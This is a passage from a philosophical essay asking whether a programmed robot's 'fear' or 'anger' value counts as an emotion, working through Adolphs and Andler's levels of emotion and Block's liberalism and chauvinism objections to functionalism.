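They don't require every emotion to have every feature, only most of them. The courier robot's fear value has more of these features than one might expect. It varies in intensity, depends on an appraisal, responds to anything that endangers the parcel, and interrupts the delivery. It is arguably also negative, since the robot acts to reduce it. But it lacks persistence, regulation, varied effects, and any influence on the rest of the system.

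A programmer could add persistence in one line. Suppose the program sets fear every second to the larger of importance × likelihood and nine-tenths of fear's previous value. When the owner catches the dog, importance × likelihood drops to 0.08, but fear falls only from 0.40 to 0.36, then 0.324, then 0.292. The robot keeps retreating for over two seconds after the danger has passed. If Level 3 only required some persistence, this would be enough. Adolphs and Andler's "seconds to minutes" is more demanding, but a slower decay would satisfy it just as easily.

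The full set is harder to program than any single item. Adolphs and Andler describe emotions as "semiflexible", by which they mean that an emotion has a limited range of causes, effects and durations, and that learning can widen the range. They compare this to knowing what to do in a restaurant, which allows a lot of variation within limits. They also adopt the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's idea that emotions interrupt what a creature is doing when it meets a new challenge. A grazing antelope has many things to attend to, and it drops them when it sees a lion. The courier also stops when it meets a dog, but it has only one goal and one way of responding, so the interruption has much less to reorganize.

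Adolphs and Andler also give a reason for leaving some details out. Fear makes an animal want to get away from a predator, but whether it turns left or right depends on the terrain, the light and the obstacles, which other processes handle. A theory of fear that included every turn would be a theory of the whole animal. This is a good argument against adding outputs indiscriminately, but it leaves open where fear's own effects end.

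Adolphs and Andler also require a history that determines what a state is for, which isn't part of any of the five levels. They hold that a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of a person, created a moment ago, would lack this history and so have no emotions. Scarantino objects that the duplicate would share all our present capacities, which are what a functionalist uses emotions to explain. Adolphs and Andler reply that history is needed to distinguish a state that works properly from one that malfunctions. A rat's fear in a laboratory experiment does nothing for its survival, but it counts as fear because such a state protected rats in the past. They also accept human engineering as a source of function. So a requirement about history would exclude the duplicate but not the courier, whose programmer gave the fear value its purpose.

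Animal researchers already use shorter versions of the list. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* reports four features from Adolphs's work with David Anderson: valence (positive or negative), intensity, persistence and generalization. *Examining affective structure in chickens* aims to measure these four features in chickens using the places the birds come to prefer.

*Animal emotion* argues that when researchers define emotions differently, they can reach different conclusions about which animals have them. It quotes Anderson and Adolphs's definition of an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that gives rise to physiological, behavioural and cognitive responses. This is broad enough to include a great many animals, but taken literally it excludes every robot, because robots have no nervous system. The definition is therefore neither finer nor coarser than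 Level 3, which places no condition on what the system is made of.

### Whether feeling can be left out

None of the five levels includes how fear feels. Adolphs and Andler give several reasons for setting feeling aside, at least for now. Scientists have studied vision and memory successfully without first explaining conscious experience, and there is no agreed way to study consciousness. They also think relying on feelings would make it impossible to study emotion in animals, infants or people who have lost the use of language, because verbal reports are the only widely accepted measure of feelings.

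Adolphs and Andler also argue that feelings don't distinguish emotions from other states. Pain and hunger feel good or bad and motivate behaviour, as emotions do, and they see no principled difference in the feelings alone. If we say that fear differs from hunger because of what accompanies the feeling, then we are distinguishing them by the accompaniments rather than by the feeling itself.

Many people think that a functional specification leaves out the most important part of emotion, conscious feeling. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* says that researchers since William James have often regarded feeling as central to emotion or even as its defining feature. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* reports that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux opposes using the word "emotion" for animals other than humans and speaks instead of "survival circuits", which detect and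 respond to challenges. Others write that an animal is in a "fear-like" state, to avoid taking a position on what it experiences.

Someone who thinks feeling is essential to emotion can accept nearly everything Adolphs and Andler say about research. It may make sense to study fear without studying feelings, just as one can study a disease through its symptoms. Their argument about pain and hunger shows at most that feeling isn't *sufficient* to identify an emotion. Feeling could still be necessary, along with the right causes and effects.

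Adolphs and Andler also admit that their approach may exclude some states that people call emotions. Awe at a piece of music, for example, may lack many of the features on their list and have no obvious adaptive role. They are inclined to conclude that such a feeling may not indicate an emotion, though they want more evidence. Someone whose account of emotion starts from feelings will see this as a reason to reject the list.

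If feeling consists in a pattern of causes and effects, as Adolphs and Andler think possible, the objection is that Level 3 is too coarse, and a functionalist can answer it by adding that pattern to the specification. If feeling doesn't consist in such a pattern, no amount of functional detail will be enough, and a program could reach Level 4 and still not be afraid. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* calls its approach functional but includes subjective experience among the things that emotions change. That is an ordinary functional condition if feeling consists in a pattern of causes and effects, and an extra requirement if it doesn't.

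### Coarse minds and fine brains

If the postman and the robot are both afraid, different things realize their fear. Philosophers call this multiple realization. Hilary Putnam used it in the 1960s to argue against identifying mental states with brain states. He thought that an octopus and a person can both be hungry but are very unlikely to share a brain state.

Bechtel and Mundale reply that Putnam and others made multiple realization look plausible by describing minds coarsely, so that human and octopus hunger came out the same, and brains finely, so that human and octopus brains came out different. They argue that when minds and brains are described at the same grain, each kind of mental state goes with one kind of brain state. Under coarse descriptions, the two animals share both a mental state and a kind of brain activity, while under fine descriptions their brains differ and so does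 their hunger, since people and octopuses look for different foods in different ways.

They support this by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a famous map of the human cortex in 1909, compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave matching areas the same numbers. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, expecting the findings to apply to people. Studying macaques to understand human sight would make little sense if every species realized vision in a completely different way.

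An experiment on ferrets shows how the grain of a functional specification can affect whether a function counts as multiply realized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how researchers rerouted the visual input of ferret embryos to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals grew up able to see, but less well than ordinary ferrets. If the function is seeing, two different parts of the brain realize it. But if the function is seeing *as well as an ordinary ferret does*, the rewired animals don't have it, so this isn't a case of multiple realization.

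Applied to fear, the argument suggests that a mouse and a person share fear at Level 3, along with brain mechanisms described at a similar grain, but share neither at Level 4. But Bechtel and Mundale limit their claim to living organisms, and their evidence comes from animals with a common ancestry. That evidence doesn't rule out a robot that meets the Level 3 specification with entirely different parts. Bechtel and Mundale also deny that their conclusion refutes functionalism, because neuroscientists use functions to identify brain areas.

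### Whether the grains can be matched

The argument requires a way to tell when a description of a mind and a description of a brain have the same grain. In *What is “the grain problem”?*, Aizawa asks what this could mean. Psychological descriptions are easy to arrange from coarse to fine, such as vision, colour vision, and colour vision with three types of receptor. The corresponding list for brains is less clear. Pete Mandik proposed pairing seeing with all the brain's processing of signals from the eye, recognizing objects by sight with processing along one pathway, and recognizing them by colour with processing in one area of that pathway. Aizawa found these pairings reasonable, but he didn't think they provided the scale Bechtel and Mundale need, which extends from what people and octopuses have in common down to one person's hunger at one moment.

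The philosopher John Zerilli argues that the demand for matching grain is impossible to follow. He also thinks it misleadingly suggests that anyone who did follow it would almost certainly find that mental states are brain states.

The set-based definition of grain helps to explain the difficulty. It determines when one specification is finer than another, but it provides no units for comparing a description of fear with a description of neurons. The only obvious sense in which the two could have the same grain is that exactly the same creatures satisfy both. Matching the grains would then guarantee that the mental state and the brain state go together, but only by definition. Anyone who believes in multiple realization will say that the description of fear is coarser than the description of neurons, and that this difference is what they mean by the term.

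A finer description doesn't rule out multiple realization either. Aizawa points out that engineers can build a 350-horsepower V8 with different cylinder sizes, compression ratios and fuels. In the discussion of Aizawa's post, Carl Gillett gave the even more specific example of a hardness of exactly 380 kilograms per square millimetre on a standard scale. He said that tooth enamel and some of the metal alloys dentists use for fillings both have this hardness, although different kinds of atoms and bonds produce it. The example shows that a precise description of what something does needn't mention what it is made of, though Aizawa acknowledges that one might doubt whether two materials ever have *precisely* the same hardness. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, defends a similar view, using examples from early vision to argue that different physical mechanisms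 perform the same functions and that grouping them together doesn't require artificially coarse categories.

But only something very like a brain may be able to satisfy a sufficiently fine description of what a brain does. Cao argues for this on the grounds that brains do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical signals, and that evolution has closely intertwined their information processing with their metabolism. Cao makes an exception for narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, for which far fewer of the brain's functions matter. The gap between Levels 3 and 5 therefore matters especially for software. A program might have a state that persists and redirects attention without anything like a metabolism, but it couldn't have the effects of human fear on the heart without a heart or something that worked like one.

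Instead of matching grains, Zerilli favours a principled way of deciding which differences between particular cases matter, and he sees Lawrence Shapiro's work as an attempt to provide one. Shapiro's example is a pair of corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. They realize the function of removing corks in the same way, because both metals are rigid enough and nothing else about them affects the cork. By the same reasoning, moving the courier program to another chip doesn't give its fear a new kind of realizer if the new chip stores and passes on the same values.

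Shapiro adds that few interesting laws will be true of two things that work in relevantly different ways. Camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects both let an animal see, but he calls generalizations of this sort "numbingly dull". At Level 1, a smoke alarm and a frightened person have about as little in common. At Level 3, a mouse and a person share more, including how fear outlasts a threat and how it affects attention, so a scientist has more reason to group them together.

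Bechtel and Mundale think the appropriate grain depends on the purpose of the comparison. Human and octopus hunger are the same if the question is whether an animal will look for food, and different if the question is what it will eat. This approach works well for predicting behaviour, but it is less satisfying as an answer to the specificity problem, the question of which grain defines fear, because whether the courier is afraid of the dog doesn't seem to depend on who is asking.

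## Liberalism: coarse roles that admit too much

If the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, then some specifications of fear are simply too coarse, and a system can meet them without being afraid. Block calls this fault liberalism. Functionalists had already found it in behaviourism, and in *Troubles with Functionalism* Block argues that their own definitions have it too. Applied to fear, his argument is:

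1. The system satisfies the functional specification of fear.
2. The system is not afraid.
3. Therefore, satisfying the specification is not sufficient for being afraid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a functionalist has to deny one of them or improve the specification.

### The taped "ouch"

Block's simplest example is a machine with artificial skin and a recording of "ouch". Its two internal states have the causal relations that his toy theory assigns to pain and worry, but he thinks it is obvious that the machine feels no pain.

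The extended courier is a similar machine for fear, but an even simpler one is enough. Suppose a motion sensor closes a relay, and the relay reverses a pair of wheels and closes a second relay, which makes a camera sweep the room. This device satisfies the small theory of fear, with the second relay in the role of worry, but hardly anyone would say it was afraid.

The weak part of the specification is the theory behind it, which has only two internal states and a few causal links. Speaks (2018) notes in *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia* that the natural reply is that the real role is much more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that patient questioning can bring out common-sense platitudes that people already accept but don't think of at once. For fear, these might include that a frightened person can be reassured, and may feel foolish afterwards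 if the danger was imaginary. Adding them would exclude the two relays. Block's next example is meant to show that a functionalist can't escape the problem just by adding more states and links.

### A head full of little men

For this example, Block needs a complete description of how a system moves from state to state, which he calls a machine table. His illustration is a machine that sells Coke for a dime (ten cents) and also accepts nickels (five cents):

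| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to State 2 | Coke; go to State 1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in State 1 | Coke and a nickel; go to State 1 |

One could call a Coke machine's State 1 "wanting a dime" and its State 2 "wanting a nickel". No functionalist thinks that the machine wants anything, but some early functionalists, including Putnam, identified mental states with states in a far larger table that would describe a human being.

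Block then imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Signals from the sense organs light up lamps inside the head, and buttons there work the muscles. A crowd of little men watches the lamps, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man is responsible for one square of your machine table. For example, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to "M" if the card reads "G" and lamp 17 comes on. Together the men realize the whole table, so the body reacts to everything as you would. In a second version, a billion people in China do the same job by radio for an hour.

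Suppose a dog runs at the body during that hour. The lamps come on, people press their buttons, and the body backs away and keeps glancing over its shoulder. The system goes through the same machine-table states, in the same order, as you would. Block calls such systems "homunculi-headed", from the Latin for "little men".

One might deny the first premise by objecting that the crowd runs too briefly or too slowly. Block replies that an hour is enough, because a system's organization depends on what it *would* do, and the men have instructions for inputs that never arrive. He also imagines beings so slow that we could communicate with them only by time-lapse photography, and he sees no contradiction in their having minds. The speed objection is harder to dismiss for fear, since Level 3 requires fear to last seconds to minutes, and a body that backs away an hour late hasn't avoided the dog.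 But this excludes only slow crowds, and Block's argument requires only that a fast one be possible in principle.

The crowd's table has plenty of states and links, but it doesn't specify how the system gets from one state to the next. Block points out that the crowd may differ from us in both information processing and physiology, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that our mental states depend on one or the other.

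### Whether the crowd lacks a mind

The second premise relies on intuition, and Block admits that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. A lump of grey tissue also seems an unlikely place for feelings, but each of us knows from our own case that brains can have them. Block adds that people built the crowd to copy us, so its design explains its screams better than pain does.

This last point also applies to the courier, whose recorded protest imitates human indignation and so is poor evidence that the robot is angry. The program doesn't copy anyone's retreat, though. The stored value explains why the robot backs away, whether or not that value is fear.

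In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) think a functionalist can reasonably deny the second premise. In their version, each citizen does the work of one neuron. They suggest that we deny the crowd a mind because it is too big for us to see as one thing. An intelligent microbe travelling through a human brain might make the same mistake, because it would see only widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals.

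Their version may be easier to accept than Block's original because it copies the brain in more detail. Block says that intuition seems to break down when each little man simulates a neuron. However, a functionalist who overrules intuition about the crowd can't dismiss a smoke alarm's fear *only* because the idea sounds absurd. The functionalist needs another reason for saying that Level 1 is too coarse.

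Putnam tried to avoid this kind of case by stipulating that an organism can't feel pain if it divides into parts which themselves have the organization needed for pain. He didn't want a swarm of bees to count as a single creature in pain. Block objects that a ban on all such parts would exclude pregnant women. A narrower ban would cover only parts crucial to how the whole works. Against this, he imagines tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons to mimic ordinary matter. You settle in their region of space and eat food made of this matter, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. Your neurons work exactly as before, so you can presumably still feel pain, but the narrower ban would imply that you can't.

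Block concedes that someone could rewrite the ban to allow for the spaceships, but he considers that ad hoc. Either way, a ban on minded parts does not exclude the relay device or the courier, because neither has any.

### Fear without the feeling

Block's main doubt concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of pain. His absent qualia argument is that if the crowd can be in the functional state that supposedly *is* pain while feeling nothing, then pain isn't that state. This suggests another reply, that the crowd could be afraid without feeling afraid.

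Block's own treatment of belief gives this reply some support. He describes another crowd, whose members carry out the basic operations of human psychology. One produces items from a list, for instance, and another checks whether they match something else. Every true psychological theory about us is also true of this system. Block accepts that it has beliefs and memories, and doubts only that it has qualia. So if fear, like belief, does not require qualia, the second crowd can be afraid.

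It isn't clear that fear is like belief. In *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), the philosopher William Lycan describes Harry, a humanoid robot. He says some people will readily grant that Harry has something like beliefs, but will find it harder to grant him desires, and harder still to grant him hopes and embarrassments. Even those who grant all of these may deny that Harry feels anything. Fear seems to combine belief, desire and feeling, since it involves taking something to be dangerous, wanting to get away from it and, usually, feeling a certain way.

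In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block counts emotions, along with sensations and perceptions, among the states that have experiential properties. He also suggests that pain may have two components, a felt quality and a functional state, because frontal lobotomy patients typically report that they still have pains but no longer mind them. If fear also has two components, Block's second crowd has one of them, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call that component "fear".

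Adolphs and Andler set feelings aside for research. A functionalist who does so when defining fear must therefore either deny that feeling is part of fear or accept that the functional role defines only part of it. The relay device remains a problem, because it lacks most of the functional component as well as feeling.

### The economy of Bolivia

Some creatures might have no arms, legs or neurons. To allow for them, a specification could list inputs and outputs only as "input 1", "output 1" and so on, without saying what they are, and require only that they stand in the right causal relations to the internal states.

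Block's counterexample is a wealthy sheikh who gains control of Bolivia's economy and, if he is clever enough, makes it functionally equivalent to himself. Money flowing in and out of the country serves as input and output. The internal states can be any economic quantities, however artificial, such as "the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments". When the sheikh meets a fierce dog, the corresponding event in Bolivia might be a rise in tin exports, which would eventually change what the country pays out. Block regards it as a fixed point in the debate that the economy has no mental states.

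A functionalist can deny the first premise by describing the inputs and outputs. All five levels of fear require threats and avoidance, and a rise in tin exports is not a threat. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson favour specifying inputs and outputs in terms of the surroundings in this way. They would also deny that the China crowd would have a mind if it had no body attached, because the crowd would only be passing numbers around.

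However, "threat" and "avoidance" are broad terms. Suppose speculators attack Bolivia's currency, the central bank's reserves fall, and the fall triggers a rise in interest rates that saves the currency. A threat has caused an internal state, which has averted the danger much as sprinklers put out a fire. Leaving aside whether a group of people can be afraid, the economy seems to reach Level 1 even without the sheikh's intervention. One could narrow the terms to bodily injury and running away, but this would exclude creatures that face other dangers or can't run. Block doubts that any description of inputs and outputs is neither too broad nor too narrow.

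### The courier as a spreadsheet

The courier program can be turned into a table. Suppose it records importance and likelihood to two decimal places, from 0.00 to 1.00. Each then has 101 possible values, which makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations, and a patient person could give each one a row in a spreadsheet:

| Importance | Likelihood of loss | Fear | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Retreat |
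| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Continue |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Continue |

On a laptop, this spreadsheet doesn't even reach Level 1, since no dog affects it and it avoids nothing. But if the robot used it in place of the multiplication, finding the right row and acting on the entry under "Fear", the robot would move exactly as before. It would also react correctly to parcels it never actually carries.

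Deleting the "Fear" column makes little difference, because the robot can read the action directly, and being on a row marked "Retreat" is itself a state that dogs cause and that causes retreat. A Ramsey sentence requires only that there be *some* such state, so Level 1 admits the table with or without a fear value.

Perhaps a specification should also require a certain inner organization. Philosophers usually discuss this requirement using Block's "Blockhead", which has a table covering every situation that could arise in a person's life. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version in which an Excel workbook replaces your brain. The computer finds the current sensory input in the first column of a sheet, sends the output in the second column to your muscles, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. It needs many sheets because with only one it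 would always respond to the same input in the same way and could never learn.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson deny that Blockhead thinks. They compare it to someone who is no good at chess but plays well by looking up every move in a table that grandmasters have prepared. Your dispositions on Tuesday develop from your state on Monday and what has happened since. But Blockhead's responses for Tuesday already exist on Monday, and Monday's events determine only which of them it uses.

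We can try out this requirement on the version of the courier whose fear fades gradually, because there each new value depends partly on the last one. There are two ways to put that program in a table:

- **By current state.** Add a column for the previous fear value. This takes 10,201 × 101 = 1,030,301 rows, which the robot uses again every second.
- **By history.** List every possible sequence of inputs. There are 10,201 sequences after one second, about 104 million after two and over a trillion after three. After twenty seconds there are more than 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

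The requirement excludes the history table, because an earlier fear value in that table doesn't help produce a later one. But it allows the table of current states. In that table, a value of 0.40 leads the robot to a row containing 0.36, so earlier fear does cause later fear, and the robot uses the same table on Monday and Tuesday. The requirement therefore allows a table that would fit on a cheap memory card, although it excludes one that nobody could build for more than a few seconds of operation.

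Pelczar rejects the requirement altogether. He imagines that before you were born, a demon wrote down every state your brain might enter, and that the demon now puts your brain into the appropriate state at each moment. He says you would still have all your beliefs. He concludes that a system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has the same beliefs and desires, whatever happens in between. He argues separately that, as a matter of natural law, it would also have the same conscious experiences.

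If Pelczar is right, Level 3's requirement that fear redirect attention could mean only that fear changes what the system would do. This reading gives up much of what distinguished functionalism from behaviourism. A functionalist who wants to keep that distinction can require separate internal states for fear, worry and belief, each with its own causes and effects. Blockhead would probably fail this test, but a crowd in which every citizen does the job of one neuron would pass.

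### Requiring a purpose

Lycan answers liberalism by holding that a state realizes a role only if playing that role is its purpose. On this view, called teleofunctionalism, a mind consists of subsystems that serve purposes. A state's purpose can come from evolution or, in an artefact, from a designer.

One argument for this view is that everything has many effects, and only some of them are part of its function. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The courier's fear value makes the robot retreat and also uses a little of its battery. Piccinini reports in *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?* that Lycan said purely causal versions of functionalism don't deserve the name, because they don't specify which of the many causal relations matter.

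How much this excludes depends on what counts as the right purpose. If any purpose will do, the sheikh can say that an economic quantity is there to play the role of his fear. If the purpose of fear has to be protection from danger, his economy fails, since he arranged it only to copy himself. The China crowd fails for the same reason, even if it copies a human brain neuron by neuron. Some functionalists will think this requirement excludes too much.

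The requirement is much less effective at excluding simple devices that people build for a practical reason. A smoke alarm with sprinklers is meant to protect people from fire. The courier's programmer included the fear value to protect the parcel, and someone might install the two relays to keep a robot out of people's way. All three have a suitable purpose, so excluding them takes a finer specification of what the state does.

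Another problem with basing purposes on the past is that a newly created duplicate would have no fear, because it has no history. In a comment on Piccinini's post, Eric Thomson objects that if such a duplicate behaved just like us but had no feelings, feelings would make no difference to behaviour. He suggests that purposes could instead depend on a part's present job in a control system, such as a thermometer's job of detecting temperature in a thermostat. He admits that control systems are hard to define. The courier would presumably count as one, since it adjusts its movements to keep the risk to its parcel low.

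Block reports that Lycan also suggested including much of human physiology in the theory that defines mental states. This would exclude the relays, the courier and the crowd, but also any creature whose body works very differently from ours.

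## Chauvinism: detailed roles that exclude too much

Block calls it chauvinism to deny a creature a mind merely because it works differently from us. Functionalists first brought this charge against physicalists, who identify pain with a particular brain state and so have to say that a creature without a brain can't be in pain. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block brings the same charge against functionalists, arguing that any version of their theory strict enough to avoid liberalism will exclude creatures that clearly have minds.

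### Block's Martians

Suppose we meet Martians and get on well with them. We trade with them, read their novels and philosophy journals, watch their films, and find them about as different from us as other people are. The platitudes of common-sense psychology work roughly as well for them as for us. (Lewis has a Martian too, with hydraulics in place of neurons, but he uses it for another purpose.)

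Psychologists from the two planets then compare notes and discover that the underlying processes are very different. Block describes the difference as if two designers had made opposite choices:

- An ability can be innate or learned.
- A brain can use a lot of memory to save on computation, or compute a lot to save on memory.
- A reasoner can have a few axioms and many rules of inference, or many axioms and a few rules.

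Humans and Martians differ in these ways as much as they can while still being roughly alike as adults. Block asks whether we should stop believing that Martians enjoy our films because of this, and they should doubt that we learn from their textbooks. He thinks such doubts would be "crude human chauvinism".

Block admits that in some versions of his story the Martians might not have minds, or there might be no fact about whether they do. But he needs only one version in which they clearly do, because psychofunctionalism based on human psychology denies them minds in every version. He accepts that matching human psychology is sufficient for whatever mental states psychology covers, but objects to making it necessary. Nobody has a universal psychology that would cover Martians as well, so human psychology is the only kind available.

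Block defends counting inner differences against the crowd of little men but not against the Martians. His principle is that if the only reason to think something has a mind is that somebody built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences in its inner workings are a reason to doubt that it has one. Nobody built the Martians to copy us, so when they laugh at a film, the obvious explanation is that they find it funny. This principle about evidence gives us more reason to trust the Martians' laughter than the crowd's screams, but it doesn't tell us what either would need in order to be amused or in pain.

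### An angry Martian

The five levels for fear have counterparts for anger. The cause becomes an offence that someone is to blame for, and the typical effect becomes protest or retaliation instead of avoidance.

Suppose a Martian philosopher finds that a human reviewer has misquoted her. She writes a sharp letter to the journal, raises the subject at dinner, and snaps at a colleague who had nothing to do with it. A week later, she still notices every slip in the reviewer's articles. She seems to reach Level 3, because her state depends on her beliefs and goals, outlasts the offence, spreads to other targets, and affects what she attends to and remembers.

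Level 4 also requires the exact patterns that psychologists find in experiments on people. Suppose that angry people recognize familiar insults faster than new ones, because they have stored the familiar ones. The Martian stores very little and works out each case afresh, so familiarity doesn't help her. With invented figures, the results might be:

| | Familiar insult | New insult | Time saved by familiarity |
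|---|---|---|---|
| Angry human | 0.6 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Angry Martian | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds | None |

If Level 4 includes this pattern, the Martian is not angry. Hardly anyone who had read her letter would conclude that from a missing 0.3 seconds. Block makes the same point about thinking, desiring and enjoying, which he says Martians could do even if they behaved differently from us in subtle experiments.

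We could relax Level 4 by allowing larger departures from the human average, but a margin wide enough to include someone who saves no time would make the condition about familiar insults almost pointless.

A theory that specifies how anger develops would also exclude too much. Suppose human babies resent being held down as soon as they are born, while Martian children have to learn to. A specification that required the innate reaction would exclude the Martian philosopher even if her anger now worked exactly like ours.

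A detailed role can also wrongly exclude some humans. In a note, Block asks whether the relevant psychological theories should cover all mammals, all humans, or only humans capable of *Weltschmerz*, a weary sadness about the state of the world. A Level 4 based on experiments with adults would probably exclude a two-year-old having a tantrum.

Someone can reject Level 4 because of the Martian and still deny that the courier program is angry. The Martian meets the conditions of Level 3, but the program doesn't, because its anger value has no effect on how the robot handles its next delivery or its next pedestrian.

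### Four ways to describe a punch

So far, humans and Martians have had much the same inputs and outputs. They can all read a review and write a letter. Block's other argument is about creatures that can't, and it applies to analytic functionalism as well as psychofunctionalism. A definition of anger has to describe what anger makes a creature do, and Block finds fault with each way of doing this:

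| Description of the output | Problem |
|---|---|
| Signals in certain motor neurons | Excludes everything without neurons, including machines |
| Movements of arms and legs | Excludes snakes and any snake-like creatures that have minds |
| "Output 1", "output 2" and so on | Admits systems such as the Bolivian economy |
| "Punching the offending person" | Describes an action, and so brings the mind back in |

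The last problem is that a functionalist is supposed to define anger without using mental terms, but calling a movement a punch implies something about what the person meant to do. If a man's arm flies out during a seizure and hits someone, he hasn't punched anyone. Inputs raise the same difficulty, because an insult is more than a sequence of sounds.

A functionalist could join many detailed roles with "or", so that anger is the state that makes humans swing their fists, *or* makes snakes bare their fangs, *or* makes creatures of some other kind emit strong magnetic fields. Block objects that such a list might be infinitely long. Even a list of every species that ever exists would leave out creatures that could have existed but never did, and it wouldn't explain what all angry creatures have in common. Functionalists themselves reject such lists when physicalists propose that pain is one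 brain state in humans or another in octopuses.

Block then argues that no physical description could work, however it is written. He imagines a person so badly burned that the best way to communicate is through an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Listeners agree to read the pattern from an exciting thought as a dot and the pattern from a dull thought as a dash, so the patient can spell out messages in Morse code. Other people could reply by stimulating the patient's brain to cause long or short afterimages. Block doesn't think this is very far-fetched, and he cites a 1976 newspaper report about work at UCLA in which a subject wearing electrodes moved an object through a maze by thinking.

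If a visitor insults the patient, the patient can spell out an angry answer. The output is then activity in the very organ that realizes the anger. Block's argument runs as follows:

1. No physical description fits all and only the possible realizations of a mental state.
2. The physical states that realize mental states can also be an essential part of a creature's inputs and outputs, as they are for the burned patient.
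3. So no physical description fits all and only the inputs and outputs of creatures with minds.

Functionalists can't easily reject the first premise, because they use it themselves against physicalism. They might question the second by saying that the patient's output is the message the equipment prints, not the brain activity. But printed messages are no better as a general description of anger's outputs, since most angry creatures don't produce them.

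Block claims to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have refuted functionalism. In his view, anyone who thinks there is a suitable description of inputs and outputs now has to sketch one.

### What a movement would bring about

Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, considers how to describe behaviour, using the example of kicking a ball to a team-mate. That ordinary description presupposes a good deal about what the player wants and believes, and also that there is a ball, a pitch and a team. Describing the bending knee and the speed of the foot would avoid these assumptions, but most people don't know such details, and the description would never fit aliens with differently shaped bodies. Lewis thinks we shouldn't rule out in advance that common-sense psychology applies to aliens.

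Lewis therefore suggests describing the movement by what it would do in certain circumstances. The player's body moved in such a way that, on a flat surface in normal gravity, with a suitable ball in front and a suitable team-mate some distance away, the foot would have sent the ball to within the team-mate's reach. This description leaves out the player's mind and requires no particular shape of body except some sort of foot. It could be true of a mindless machine thrashing about in free fall with no ball near it. Lewis wants to show that we can remove the assumptions from our ordinary descriptions, not to insist that we use such clumsy ones.

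A functionalist could describe avoidance in the same way:

x's output is avoidance ⟺ in suitable circumstances C, that output would make harm from the threat less likely.

A snake's slither and the courier's reversing wheels both count as avoidance, since the definition doesn't mention legs or intentions. The burned patient can avoid things too, because the patient's brain activity would get an unwelcome visitor to leave if the right equipment and someone who reads Morse code were available.

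The word "suitable" is a weak point, however. With the right equipment, almost anything would cause almost anything else. An engineer could connect a robot to the Bolivian customs office so that a rise in tin exports caused the robot to back away from a dog. If those circumstances are suitable, then rising tin exports count as avoidance even when no robot is connected.

Lewis's footballer needs only gravity, a surface, a ball and another player, none of which has to decode anything. But if we allow only circumstances that involve no decoding, we exclude the burned patient, who depends on a decoder. A compromise would be to allow only decoders that are in use. This would include the patient, whose listeners do read the EEG, and exclude the economy, because nobody has wired up the customs office. Yet Block's wealthy sheikh could pay someone to do the wiring, and the functionalist would then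 need another reason for saying the economy has no mind.

### Simulated streets and lines of text

Suppose the courier's programmer tests the software in a simulated street before loading it onto a robot. The test involves no real dog or wheels. The program receives numbers like those the robot's camera would supply and sends the command to reverse.

On Lewis's approach, this command counts as avoidance, just as a kick in free fall still counts as that sort of kick. The command would have turned real wheels if the program had been running on the robot, which is hardly a contrived circumstance, since the programmer wrote the program for that robot. The absence of a real dog doesn't matter much either, because people can be afraid of a dog that turns out to be a shadow. So if the courier were afraid in the street, it would be hard to deny that the same program was afraid in the simulator.

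The software characters in AGIMUD, Berga's text-based multiplayer world, are harder to classify because no robot body is planned for them. Suppose a character flees an attacker by moving to another room, and the software then stops subtracting points from its health. The move prevents a further fall in a stored number. Whether this is avoidance depends on what counts as harm. If harm includes any outcome that the character's program works to prevent, the character avoids harm, and we don't need to imagine a body for it. But if harm means injury to a body, the character only represents avoidance.

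A line of text such as "I back away from the dog" may seem even further from real avoidance. In a language agent that controls a robot, other code could turn the sentence into a command that makes the robot retreat. In an ordinary chat, the sentence moves nothing. It *would* move a robot if someone fed it to such code, but so would the same sentence copied from a novel. To exclude the novel, a specification has to require that a threat caused an internal state which then caused the sentence, so we can't tell whether the sentence is avoidance without looking at how the system produced it.

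Text can also have effects that don't depend on movement, real or imaginary. A program can refuse a request, change the subject or ask someone to stop, and any of these may end the exchange that caused the state. The burned patient can't do much more than this. A rule that text never counts as avoidance would therefore exclude a person who can communicate only by spelling out words.

### Whether anger needs a body

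The burned patient might also be unable to tense a muscle or clench a fist. Level 5 requires the bodily changes that usually accompany the emotion. If these belong to the role of anger, a program without a body can't be angry, however complicated its internal states are.

Philosophers have discussed how functionalism applies to emotions since at least 1980, when Georges Rey published "Functionalism and the Emotions" in the collection *Explaining Emotions*. In *Georges Rey, Emoções e Funcionalismo* (2018), Góis discusses Rey and defends cognitivism, the view that emotions essentially consist in cognitive states such as judgements. On a strong version of cognitivism, the bodily changes that come with anger are only its effects, and something could be angry without them.

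Vaidya defends a view of this kind about anger, arguing from the way people regulate their emotions that no particular set of bodily changes is essential to it. For example, a woman whose neighbour has cut down her hedge might breathe slowly until her heart stops pounding, while still believing that he wronged her and planning to complain. If she is still angry, anger doesn't require a pounding heart.

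But someone could describe her as no longer angry. People do say "I'm not angry any more, but what you did was wrong", which suggests that the judgement can outlast the anger. Even if she is still angry, the example shows only that anger can occur without a pounding heart on a particular occasion. A functionalist can define anger by what it *typically* causes, which could still include a pounding heart.

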